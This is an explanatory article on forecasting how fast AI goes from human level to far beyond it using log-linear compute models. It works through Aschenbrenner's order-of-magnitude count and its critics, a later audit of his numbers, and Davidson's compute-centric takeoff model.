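# Forecasting AI takeoff speed from steady intelligence gains per tenfold increase in compute

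## What do these models assume?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from a stated level near human ability to a stated level far above it. The shorter the period, the faster the takeoff. Nobody has observed a complete takeoff, so forecasters rely on models. One family of models assumes that an AI system's ability rises by about the same amount each time its training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 would then raise ability about as much as going from 10 to 100. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* counts these tenfold steps to forecast human-level AI, and Tom Davidson's 2023 model for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy uses them to measure the distance to human-level AI.

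### Where takeoff starts and stops

Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate 100%. He calls the 20% starting point "fairly arbitrary", but a single success such as self-driving cars could be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. He also considered measuring takeoff by how long economic growth takes to rise from 5% to 30% a year. Growth is easier to measure, but AI ability could increase rapidly while bottlenecks elsewhere held the economy back.

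In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines takeoff as the period from human-level AI to superintelligence, which starts roughly where Davidson's takeoff ends. Davidson estimated the length of both periods. His median for his own was three years, but he guessed less than one year for Bostrom's, mainly because human-level AI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold. The two estimates are consistent because they cover different periods.

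Later forecasts again define the start and end of takeoff differently. The milestones in *AI futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) include an "automated coder" (AI that fully automates coding) and superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks). *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, defines takeoff as only the time from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence and beyond. A forecast that starts at the automated coder must also include the time between automating coding and doing good research, so two forecasts of a "two-year" takeoff may cover different periods.

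### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Because these numbers are so large, it is easier to count orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A hundredfold increase, for example, is 2 OOMs. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which is about 0.7 OOMs a year.

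Developers also learn to do more with each operation. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen since a base year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as that fixed level. By 2019, a newer network could reach the same accuracy with 44 times less compute, equivalent to efficiency doubling every 16 months.

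Language models seem to have improved faster. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold per year. The confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly reduction of about 1.8-fold to 5-fold.

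Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP in the base year. Some years later, better methods reach the same performance with 10²³ FLOP, so algorithmic efficiency has risen from 1 to 10. If the developer now uses 10²⁵ FLOP with the new methods, effective compute is 10²⁵ × 10, or 10²⁶ FLOP, because the old methods would have needed about that much to do as well. Effective compute has grown by two orders of magnitude, one from more training compute and one from better algorithms.

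Hernandez and Brown estimated how much effective compute grew between 2012 and 2018. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and algorithmic efficiency grew 25-fold, so effective compute grew 7.5-million-fold, or nearly seven orders of magnitude. They described this estimate as the more speculative part of their paper.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency, so their growth rates add when measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs). Fivefold annual growth in training compute (0.7 OOMs) and threefold annual growth in efficiency (about 0.5 OOMs) together give fifteenfold annual growth in effective compute, or roughly 1.2 OOMs a year.

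These models assume that a better algorithm is equivalent to more chips, and they combine the two into a single quantity called effective compute. Effective compute has no absolute value. It is defined only relative to a chosen measure of performance and a chosen reference model, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains. The same innovation may also save different proportions of compute at different scales. *GATE* (2025), which sets out an economic model of AI automation, gives the example of an innovation that halves the compute needed for a tiny network and cuts it tenfold for a gigantic one. A single efficiency multiplier cannot represent both savings. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides experimental support for this concern, since its estimated rate of algorithmic progress depended strongly on which older algorithm the researchers chose for comparison.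 *GATE* still uses effective compute as a useful simplification, and every other model in this family uses it too.

### The straight line

Write I for a system's ability and E for its effective compute. The shared rule is then

I = a + b · log₁₀(E)

The constant a sets where the scale begins, and b is the gain per order of magnitude. Multiplying E by ten raises log₁₀(E) by 1, so I rises by b. This log-linear assumption means, most importantly, that b stays the same from weak systems to systems smarter than any human.

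The speed of progress follows in two lines. Take the same system family at an earlier date and a later date and subtract one equation from the other. The constant a cancels:

I₂ − I₁ = b · (log₁₀E₂ − log₁₀E₁)

The bracket on the right is the number of OOMs that effective compute has gained in between. Divide both sides by the number of years, and if g stands for the yearly growth of E in OOMs,

speed of progress = b · g

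The length of a takeoff is the distance between its two chosen ends divided by that speed.

Ability is commonly measured in standard deviations (SDs), which describe how widely people differ. About two thirds of people fall within 1 SD of the average, and on most IQ scales 1 SD is 15 points. Suppose each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute adds 1 SD, and effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year, so AI gains 1.2 SDs a year. The table shows such a system rising through a profession of two million people, starting from the median member. The ranks come from *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay by Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The last two columns are arithmetic.

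| Ability above the median | Rank among 2 million | Effective compute, compared with the start | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 SD | 1,000,000th | 1 | 0 |
| 1 SD | about 300,000th | 10 | 0.8 |
| 2 SD | about 50,000th | 100 | 1.7 |
| 3 SD | about 2,700th | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 4 SD | about 63rd | 10,000 | 3.3 |
| 5 SD | just above the best | 100,000 | 4.2 |
| 11 SD | far outside the human range | 100 billion | 9.2 |

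In this toy model, AI takes a little over four years to go from the level of the median professional to that of the best one. Going from there to 6 standard deviations beyond the best professional takes another five years. Takeoff therefore lasts five years if it is defined as the second stage alone, and about nine if it includes both.

The answer is only as good as b and g, and errors in them pass straight through. With a gain of 2 SDs per OOM the first trip takes about two years, and with half an SD it takes more than eight. Greenblatt's own guess is around 1.2 SDs per OOM, with "huge error bars". (That this matches the 1.2 OOMs a year is a coincidence.)

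Other scales work just as well in the equation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 standard tests into one capability number per model, then fits the same kind of line to three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within a family the algorithms and data stay fixed, so the slope should reflect compute alone. Converted to tenfold steps, the average slope is about 0.39 points per OOM. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so at the average slope the difference corresponds to about 2.7 OOMs of effective compute. The flattest of the three fitted slopes gives 3.8 OOMs, and the steepest gives 2.3.

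Their version also shows how to convert algorithmic progress into compute. Better algorithms raise the whole line by about 0.3 points a year among leading models. Since the line climbs 0.39 points per OOM, the same gain would take about 0.77 extra OOMs, or six times as much compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore report that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed about sixfold a year, twice the threefold reduction estimated in 2024, though their estimates ranged from no reduction to fiftyfold. Replacing threefold with sixfold in the toy case raises g from 1.2 to nearly 1.5 and shortens the time from median to best from 4.2 years to 3.4.

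Using a single variable, I, for intelligence also assumes that ability is a single quantity. Ho and colleagues say that it is not, and that they chose one number for simplicity. In their data, Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall score predicted, and worse on a test that involves images. This makes the starting point of a takeoff forecast unclear, because a system can be well past the best human at one part of a job while it still fails at another. The forecaster has to decide what "near human ability" means for such a system.

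### Equal steps at rising prices

In these models, ability (I) is linear in the logarithm of effective compute (E), not in effective compute itself. In the toy case, doubling E adds 0.3 SDs to I, whether the system began at the median or far above the best human. The step from 4 to 5 SDs takes as many OOMs as the step from 0 to 1, but 10,000 times as much effective compute in absolute terms.

Progress looks steady over time only because compute grows exponentially. If effective compute instead rose by a fixed amount each year, say 9 times the starting amount, the first SD would arrive in year 1, the second in year 11, and the third in year 111.

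According to Epoch AI, the cost of training leading models grows 3.5-fold a year. Effective compute grows fifteenfold a year because cheaper chips and better algorithms add to the effect of higher spending. If both trends continue, each tenfold increase in effective compute takes about ten months and makes the next training run nearly three times as expensive. Five such increases would raise the cost of a training run from $100 million to $20 billion.

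Sam Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, stated a popular form of the rule in his blog post "Three Observations", writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He lists the resources as chiefly training compute, data and inference compute, which a model uses to answer questions. The effective compute in most takeoff models is narrower, covering only training. If an AI model does better because it works longer on each question, the gain comes from a resource on Altman's list, but a forecaster using a training-only takeoff model would have to attribute it to something else, probably better algorithms. Altman also gives no value for b, so nobody could calculate a date from his rule, which describes only the shape of the curve.

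In the same post, Altman claims, without giving figures, that the social and economic value of steadily rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially, so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. Continued gains under the log-linear rule depend on an assumption like this. If each extra SD were worth the same amount of money, investors would eventually refuse to pay three times as much for the next one.

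### What the line leaves out

The equation I = a + b · log₁₀(E) relates intelligence (I) to effective compute (E), not to time. To predict a takeoff date from it, a forecaster must specify the intelligence gain per tenfold increase in effective compute (b), how fast effective compute grows, and how AI affects that growth.

These models assume that each tenfold increase in compute raises intelligence, or at least test scores, by a fixed amount. Evidence for the size of that gain comes from comparing AI models of different sizes. The forecasts also need a growth rate for effective compute, which depends mostly on budgets, chip factories and research staff, so even someone who fully understood scaling could get it wrong. The toy case assumes that effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year forever, which is convenient but almost certainly false.

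The effect of AI on growth is the hardest to observe in advance. If AI systems take over part of the work of inventing better algorithms, then g depends on I, because smarter systems raise effective compute faster, which yields smarter systems. This software feedback loop can happen without new hardware. In the toy case, the next 6 SDs take five years if g stays constant, two and a half years if g doubles once AI passes the best human, and six months if it rises tenfold. The value of b is the same in all three cases, so people who agree about the straight line can still disagree about whether takeoff lasts months or years.

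## How does counting orders of magnitude lead to AGI by 2027?

In the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that by the end of 2027 AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. This is his main definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), though he sometimes uses a stricter one, the automation of basically every job that people can do remotely. To reach the 2027 date, he counts the orders of magnitude of effective compute between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4. He then projects how many more developers will add, and expects a similar number to bring a similar improvement.

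### The count

Aschenbrenner used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute: about 4×10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 in 2019, 3×10²³ for GPT-3 in 2020, and between 8×10²⁴ and 4×10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023. He concluded that GPT-4 took roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs. Gains in algorithmic efficiency were harder to count because the leading developers had stopped publishing them. He inferred 1 to 2 OOMs from indirect signs, such as OpenAI launching GPT-4 at about the same price as GPT-3 even though GPT-4 was far better.

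For the years after GPT-4 he extended two long-run trends, each worth about 0.5 OOMs a year. The table shows his totals in OOMs.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |

His best guess of 5 OOMs depends on the larger compute figure, which means a training cluster that costs more than $100 billion. The two trends together would add only 4 OOMs in four years, or a little under 5 between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2027. The earlier period also included a jump that nobody could repeat. Compute rose by about 2 OOMs in a single year between GPT-2 and GPT-3, as OpenAI went from a small experiment to a whole data centre.

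If every OOM adds the same amount of intelligence, these ranges put the new jump anywhere from half the size of the old one to a third larger, with "another GPT-2-to-GPT-4-sized jump" in the middle of that wide range.

### Unhobbling

Aschenbrenner's third source of progress is "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. Early language models had to answer hard maths problems without working through the steps, and a person who did that would usually get them wrong. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its steps, which Aschenbrenner estimates can help as much on maths and reasoning as a tenfold increase in effective compute. Scaffolding is software that has a model plan, attempt a task and criticise its attempts. GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the real programming problems in the SWE-bench test, while an agent called Devin solved 14% to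 23%. On METR's tasks for AI agents, the base version of GPT-4 scored 5%, the version OpenAI released scored 20%, and better training and tools later raised the score to nearly 40%.

He expected the largest gain to come from letting models think for longer. GPT-4 could effectively use a few hundred tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning, which he equates with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months. In 2021, a researcher had found that 1.2 OOMs more compute during play could replace 1 OOM of training compute in the board game Hex. If the same held for language models, 4 OOMs more thinking would have about the same effect as 3 OOMs more training compute, roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. This idea has held up well. DeepSeek later used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to practice problems. This raised a model's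 score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0% with no additional pretraining.

The 3 to 6 OOMs don't include gains from unhobbling. Aschenbrenner thought these were too hard to measure on the same scale, so his graph shows only base models. His conclusion still depends on unhobbling, because he forecasts an AI colleague that can work alone for weeks, and extra compute by itself would produce only a very clever chatbot.

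### From researchers to superintelligence

The next chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, begins with AI that can do AI research. Aschenbrenner expects developers to have enough chips by 2027 to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading lab in 2024. The 100 million figure depends on rough assumptions, including that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute.

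He assumes that a million times more research effort would speed up algorithmic progress only tenfold, because the automated researchers would still have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments, and good ideas get harder to find. Algorithmic progress would then rise from 0.5 to 5 OOMs a year. He treats 5 OOMs as another jump the size of GPT-2 to GPT-4, this time starting from expert level, so takeoff would last a year or less. In his slower version, the last parts of a researcher's job take another year or two to automate, the tenfold speed-up comes in 2028, and superintelligence follows by the end of the decade.

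### What is on the vertical axis?

The count so far covers only effective compute, and the essay's best-known graph links it to intelligence. The left axis shows effective compute in OOMs. The right axis labels GPT-2 as a preschooler, GPT-3 as an elementary schooler and GPT-4 as a smart high schooler, with the automated AI researcher further up. Because both axes share the same vertical scale, equal distances in OOMs are automatically equal distances in human ability.

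This is the log-linear assumption, with b set to one preschooler-to-high-schooler step per roughly 5 OOMs. Aschenbrenner uses the same value to get from GPT-4 to AGI and from AGI to superintelligence, although the comparison to school years doesn't extend to the second step.

Aschenbrenner has evidence that models improve smoothly with scale. OpenAI, for instance, found a consistent trend in performance on coding problems across six orders of magnitude of compute. He adds that one can usually find such a trend by choosing "the right log-log graph". But a smooth trend on one measure cannot establish how far a preschooler is from a high schooler, or a high schooler from a researcher.

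The labels are also too loose to show whether each OOM brings the same gain. Suppose the preschooler (GPT-2) is 4 and the smart high schooler (GPT-4) is 17. GPT-3, the elementary schooler, could then be 7 or 10. Effective compute grew by about 2 OOMs from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and, on Aschenbrenner's figures, by 2.5 to 4 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If GPT-3 was like a seven-year-old, each OOM added 1.5 years at first and 2.5 to 4 years later, so the gains per OOM were growing. If GPT-3 was like a ten-year-old, each OOM added 3 years at first and 1.8 to 2.8 years later, so they were shrinking.

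Age is also an odd measure of ability after high school. Aschenbrenner remarks that AI is developing about three times as fast as a child. Four more years at that rate would take AI from the level of a 17-year-old to that of a 29-year-old, but the gap between 17 and 29 is nothing like the gap between 4 and 17. Much of the difference between a researcher and a bright student is knowledge and practice.

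### The critics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about deep learning, replied within days in *AGI by 2027?* (Marcus, 2024). He denied that GPT-4 was equivalent to a smart high schooler, writing that it did some things better and some worse, but very few reliably. He would not hire it as a lifeguard or shop worker even if it had a robot body, and he said it did no original work of the kind that wins science fairs. He also argued that the second axis "presupposes its own conclusion", and that drawing a line through it leaves out unsolved problems such as planning and made-up answers.

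The lifeguard is irrelevant because Aschenbrenner's forecast covers only work that people can do at a computer. Reliability and originality matter much more, because a researcher needs both. Marcus exaggerated when he called every data point on the graph imaginary, because the compute figures are published estimates and only the human labels are guesses. He also wrote that progress had already fallen behind the graph's trend, because no model of 2024 beat GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had beaten the best model of 2020. Later results have weakened that objection. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was solving about 80% of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to the test on which GPT-4 on its own had solved 2%.

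Other critics asked what the "orders of magnitude" measured. The essay uses the term for FLOP, better algorithms and unhobbling, then graphs the total alongside intelligence as if the two were the same quantity. Part of the question is easy to answer, since FLOP can be counted and algorithmic efficiency has a definition, but this leaves open how compute translates into ability.

The same critics pointed out that the school labels leave out learning. A preschooler can pick up a new tool, a new game or the rules of a new playground, and can work out what to try next. GPT-2 could do none of this, so it has no place on a scale that includes learning. Aschenbrenner ignores learning at the bottom of the scale, where he compares only what a child and a model can produce at one moment, but includes it at the top, where he expects automated researchers to learn from one another's work and quickly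 build up the equivalent of millennia of experience.

Unhobbling also makes the labels harder to test. When GPT-4 fails at something an ordinary teenager can do, Aschenbrenner can reply that the model mostly has the "raw intelligence" but something is holding it back. The gains from reasoning and scaffolding show that he has sometimes been right. But if every failure counts as hobbling, no failure can be evidence against the label.

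### Does the argument need the labels?

Aschenbrenner's best defence is to drop the comparison with schoolchildren. GPT-4 was far more capable than GPT-2, whatever labels we give them. GPT-4 already wrote useful code and passed most high-school exams, so if another 5 OOMs bring another improvement of that size, the resulting system could well be able to do research. Marcus's objection to the high-school label concerns only a, the constant for the scale's starting point, so it doesn't affect the size of the improvement. The ability to do research may also be closer than the labels suggest. If a bright student is nearer to a researcher than to a preschooler, half that improvement might be enough.

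This defence is incomplete because the constant still affects the level reached after the jump, even though it doesn't affect the jump's size. To forecast AGI, Aschenbrenner has to know how far GPT-4 was from doing a researcher's job, and that distance varies by ability. One fairly sympathetic reviewer thought the high-schooler label might overstate GPT-4's long-term planning by about five OOMs. If so, the whole projected jump would only raise planning to the level shown on the graph for GPT-4 in 2023.

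The defence also still assumes that b is constant, and a single past jump with one model in the middle is very little evidence for that.

### Checking the inputs

In June 2025, a year after the essay appeared, one reader checked its numbers against public data. The reader started from GPT-4's training compute, about 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP, projected growth of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, and measured how far newer models fell from that line. The reader also used Aschenbrenner's growth rates to calculate what investment, chips, electricity and revenue should have been by mid-2025.

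| Measure | Aschenbrenner's path | Auditor's finding, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of new models | 0.5 OOMs a year | from 0.8 OOMs below the line to 0.4 above |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.5 OOMs a year | 0.2 to 0.8, midpoint about 0.55 |
| Unhobbling | similar in size to the other two | 0.2 to 0.9, middle estimate 0.56 |
| Largest training cluster | 300,000 top-end chips | 100,000 to 150,000 |
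| AI investment in 2025 | $300 billion | about $320 billion at four companies, not all of it for AI |
| AI chips shipped in 2025 | 15 to 20 million | 12 to 16 million |
| AI's share of US electricity | 3% | 2.3% to 2.9%, including power not yet delivered |
| Largest AI revenue, annualised | $10 billion by early 2025 | $13 billion at Microsoft |

The auditor concluded that the estimates "mostly check out". That seems fair for money and hardware, apart from the largest cluster, which was two to three times too small. The compute figures scatter widely, with Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training, at the bottom and xAI's Grok 3 at the top. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released a few weeks later, is about 0.2 OOMs above the line.

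The result for algorithms is weaker than it looks. The auditor multiplied together the savings from better training methods, model designs and data, got a factor of between 3.5 and 10, and spread it over the 15 months after GPT-4. But some of the research dates from as late as March 2025, two years after GPT-4. Over two years, the same savings come to about 0.3 to 0.5 OOMs a year, which moves Aschenbrenner's figure from the lower part of the range to the top. One commenter added that new training methods often seem to offer large savings but are rarely used in big training runs.

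The unhobbling estimate has a different problem, which is circularity. To express it in OOMs, the auditor converted improvements in test scores into the compute that might have produced them. Those improvements then counted as an input to progress, although the inputs are supposed to explain them.

Even a perfect audit of this kind would test only g, not b. Developers could follow Aschenbrenner's path of OOMs exactly and end up with either a much better chatbot or a superintelligence. The auditor acknowledged this and left the link between infrastructure and ability out of the audit.

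### The 2027 claim in late 2026

Aschenbrenner also predicted that the added compute would let machines "outpace many college graduates" by 2025 or 2026, in a passage quoted in The Free Press' *Who Should Control AI's Most Dangerous Secrets?* Machines now do so on tests. By mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored about 83% on GDPval, a set of tasks from professional knowledge work. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a New Yorker writer who goes further and says the prediction that AI would outperform PhDs at intellectual tasks has also come true.

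Outperforming a PhD at tasks is easier than doing a researcher's job. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important* reports that an Anthropic researcher recently announced a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which he found using the company's model Claude. If the proof holds, it is far beyond what most PhDs could manage. But a human researcher was involved, and as of mid-2026 nobody had publicly shown an AI system carrying out AI research from start to finish on its own.

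By late November 2026, Aschenbrenner's trend of 1 order of magnitude (OOM) a year had run for about 3.7 years, giving about 3.7 of the 5 OOMs in his best guess. Models should therefore be about three quarters of the way from "smart high schooler" to "automated researcher". This is hard to check because the graph marks no level between the two.

Aschenbrenner does not think AGI has arrived. On 24 November 2026 he sent a 167-page letter to investors in his hedge fund, which had just lost 65% in a quarter. Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion* reports that he expects Claude to automate 95% of Anthropic's research by November 2027, which would only just meet his original deadline. Mint's *5 bold predictions on AI, gold prices, Anthropic, Nvidia and real estate* gives his date for AGI as around 2027 or 2028, and *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on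 superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he expects superintelligence in 2028. He has a financial stake in this view because Anthropic is one of his fund's largest bets, and he is married to its chief executive's chief of staff, as Hindustan Times notes.

In his 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner expected steady trends to lead to AGI and progress to accelerate afterwards, but in his letter he thinks the acceleration has already begun. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), a Chinese account of the letter, reports METR's estimate, based on Anthropic's internal data, that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, and that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Aschenbrenner puts algorithmic progress at two to three times its old pace, well short of the tenfold speed-up in his takeoff argument. For 2027 he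 expects between two and six years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace, with a median of three.

That median fits poorly with the original count. If a year of progress at the 2024 pace means 1 OOM, then 2027 would add 3 OOMs to the nearly 4 since GPT-4, for a total of almost 7, more than the 3 to 6 the essay allowed. Aschenbrenner could therefore be right about the date but have overestimated how much progress each order of magnitude brings.

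## How does Davidson's compute-centric model estimate the length of takeoff?

Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy relates compute to the share of cognitive tasks that AI could automate. This measure of ability is harder to picture than Aschenbrenner's school years but easier to define. The length of takeoff is again a distance divided by a speed. The distance, which Davidson calls the effective FLOP gap, is how many more OOMs of effective compute it takes to train AI that can do 100% of the tasks than AI that can do 20%. The speed is how many OOMs effective compute grows per year.

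In his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson does this division for three cases, under the heading "Very tentative conclusions".

| Case | Gap | Speed | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.5 OOMs | 1.3 OOMs a year | about 3 years |
| Aggressive | 1 OOM | 2 OOMs a year | 0.5 years |
| Conservative | 8 OOMs | 0.5 OOMs a year | 16 years |

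The longest takeoff is 32 times the shortest, partly because Davidson pairs the small gap with the high speed and the large gap with the low one. With the opposite pairing, the takeoffs would last two years and four years. He pairs them this way because if human-level AI takes little compute to train, the gap can't be very large, and developers will still be using only a small fraction of the world's chips when takeoff begins. They can then cross much of the gap just by using more chips.

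A cognitive task is any part of a job that somebody could do remotely or that the brain does, which includes a plumber's diagnosis but not the work with the wrench. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from reorganising their work around the AI and could do so within a year. Automating the task also requires enough chips to replace everyone who does it. Takeoff begins when AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Such AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

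### From compute to tasks

Davidson measures effective compute relative to 2020 algorithms. His best guess is that, with those algorithms, training AI that can perform every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ FLOP, and training AI that can perform 20% of them would take 10³². He based the first number on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates training requirements partly by comparison with brains and evolution. Her median for AI that transforms the economy was 10³⁵ FLOP, and Davidson multiplied it by 10 because he thinks performing every task is harder. He got the second number by dividing the first by 10,000, his guess at the gap between the two.

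This mapping is the model's version of the log-linear assumption, with the share of tasks AI can perform in place of intelligence. The share rises by 80 percentage points over 4 OOMs, so b averages 20 points per OOM. If each OOM added exactly 20 points, AI could perform 40% of tasks at 10³³ FLOP, 60% at 10³⁴ and 80% at 10³⁵.

Davidson allows some departure from a straight line. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of his study, includes an example with 20% of tasks at 10³¹ FLOP, 50% at 10³⁴ and 100% at 10³⁶, so each OOM adds 10 percentage points up to 50% and 25 points after that. He fills in the values between 20% and 100% with a method he calls "pretty hacky", and says small changes to it make little difference to the results. His model does require that the share of tasks depend only on effective compute and that the tasks be spread out over OOMs.

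A steady rise in intelligence can produce an uneven rise in the share of tasks AI can do. Davidson borrows the roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of tasks as a landscape and AI as a rising tide. Height stands for how hard a task is for AI, and area stands for its economic value. An extra metre of water floods a whole plain but only a thin strip of a cliff. The gain in task share per OOM depends on how much economic value lies at each height, as well as on how fast the water rises. Task share also stops at 100%, so it can't measure how far AI has surpassed people.

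Grok 4 was trained with about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Five years of better algorithms multiply that by 4 at the rate Davidson assumed, or by about 240 at the threefold yearly rate from Ho and colleagues. This puts Grok 4 at roughly 2×10²⁷ to 10²⁹ in 2020 FLOP, three to five OOMs short of the 20% threshold. Anyone who thinks AI could already automate a fifth of cognitive work would need to lower that threshold.

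### How wide is the gap?

Davidson considers the gap the most important and uncertain input after the compute needed for human-level AI. No experiment measures it, so he collected indirect evidence and gave each kind a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Gap it suggests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to perform all tasks | at most 12 OOMs | 5 |
| Limits of AI in 2022 | at most about 9 OOMs | 3 |
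| Length of the tasks AI trains on | more than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Differences between domains | about 5 OOMs | 4 |
| Progress within one domain | about 5 OOMs | 3 |
| Animal brains | about 3 OOMs | 2 |
| Human brains | 2 to 3 OOMs | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | smaller than otherwise | 4 |

The largest training run in 2022 used about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, and AI plainly couldn't do 20% of cognitive work yet. That run was nearly 12 OOMs below 10³⁶, which sets the upper limit. (The published summary gives this limit as 7.5 OOMs, apparently by mistake.) Davidson also doubted that a model 300 times larger would be enough, which lowers the limit by about 2.5 OOMs.

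The evidence for a large gap comes mostly from AI being much better at some tasks than others. One extrapolation of the GPT models' scores on several language tests found that reaching 90% on the last test would take about 4 OOMs more compute than reaching it on the first. Davidson subtracted 1 OOM because newer training methods make better use of compute, then added 2 because real jobs vary more than language tests, but neither adjustment comes from data. He also compared GPT-1 with AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. The two networks are about the same size, but AlphaStar took roughly 20,000 times as much compute to train. If some jobs need AlphaStar's kind of training and others need only GPT-1's, the gap could easily exceed 4 OOMs.

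Evidence from human brain size suggests a smaller gap. Davidson found studies implying that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. Making a brain ten times larger takes 24 such increases, which would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. An AI model ten times larger needs about 100 times the training compute, because it also needs more data, so the gap would be 2 OOMs. That would make b about 55 IQ points per OOM, or 3.7 SDs, three times Greenblatt's guess. Davidson calls the extrapolation heroic. No human brain is ten times the size of another, and IQ may not describe machine abilities well, since a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers and a person with an IQ of 45 can't.

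The gap could also be small because jobs are hard to automate partially. Suppose an AI can write a presentation, but only from a plan in a special format. Somebody has to produce that plan, so the AI saves little work until it can do the planning too. If most jobs are like this, AI will be able to do 20% of the economy's tasks only shortly before it can do nearly all of them.

Davidson settled on about 4 OOMs but wouldn't be surprised by 1 or 8. He also chose the weights by judgement, and he doesn't combine them with a formula. His estimate falls to 2 or 3 OOMs if 10³⁰ FLOP is enough for human-level AI, and rises to 5 or 6 if it takes 10³⁸.

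### What sets the speed?

The model splits training compute into the money spent and the FLOP that each dollar buys:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

In his slides, Davidson estimates that effective compute grew by about 1 order of magnitude (OOM) a year in the decade before 2023, with 0.5 OOM from more spending, 0.1 from cheaper hardware and 0.4 from better algorithms. During takeoff, he expects the contribution from spending to fall to 0.3 as budgets and chip supplies run short. He expects the contributions from hardware and algorithms to double to 0.2 and 0.8 because AI helps with the research, which brings the total to 1.3 OOM a year.

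The full model calculates these rates instead of assuming them. It begins with human effort. Once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, investors and governments "wake up" to its value and spend much more. The share of the world's chips used in the largest training run then triples every year until it reaches a limit, while total spending on chips doubles every three years.

Research spending brings progress with diminishing returns. Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research doubles FLOP per dollar five times. For software, he divided the 52% yearly growth in efficiency on image recognition by the 20% yearly growth in research spending, which gives about 2.5 doublings of efficiency per doubling of spending. He then halved this to 1.25, reasoning that researchers improve faster at a task they can already test than at building something new. Keeping 2.5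 would make human-level AI arrive about three years earlier and shorten takeoff. It would also have been closer to the pace that Ho and colleagues later measured in language models.

Next the model adds AI's own contribution to research. In the simplest version, with L for human researchers, C for the effective compute running AI researchers and f for the share of tasks AI has taken over, the total research effort R is

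R = L^(1−f) × C^f

R equals L when there is no automation (f = 0) and C when automation is full (f = 1). In between, the growth rate of R is (1−f) times the growth rate of L plus f times the growth rate of C. Davidson expected human research effort to grow by about 25% a year and effective compute by about 100%, so AI contributes more to the growth of R than people do once f passes roughly a quarter, shortly after takeoff begins.

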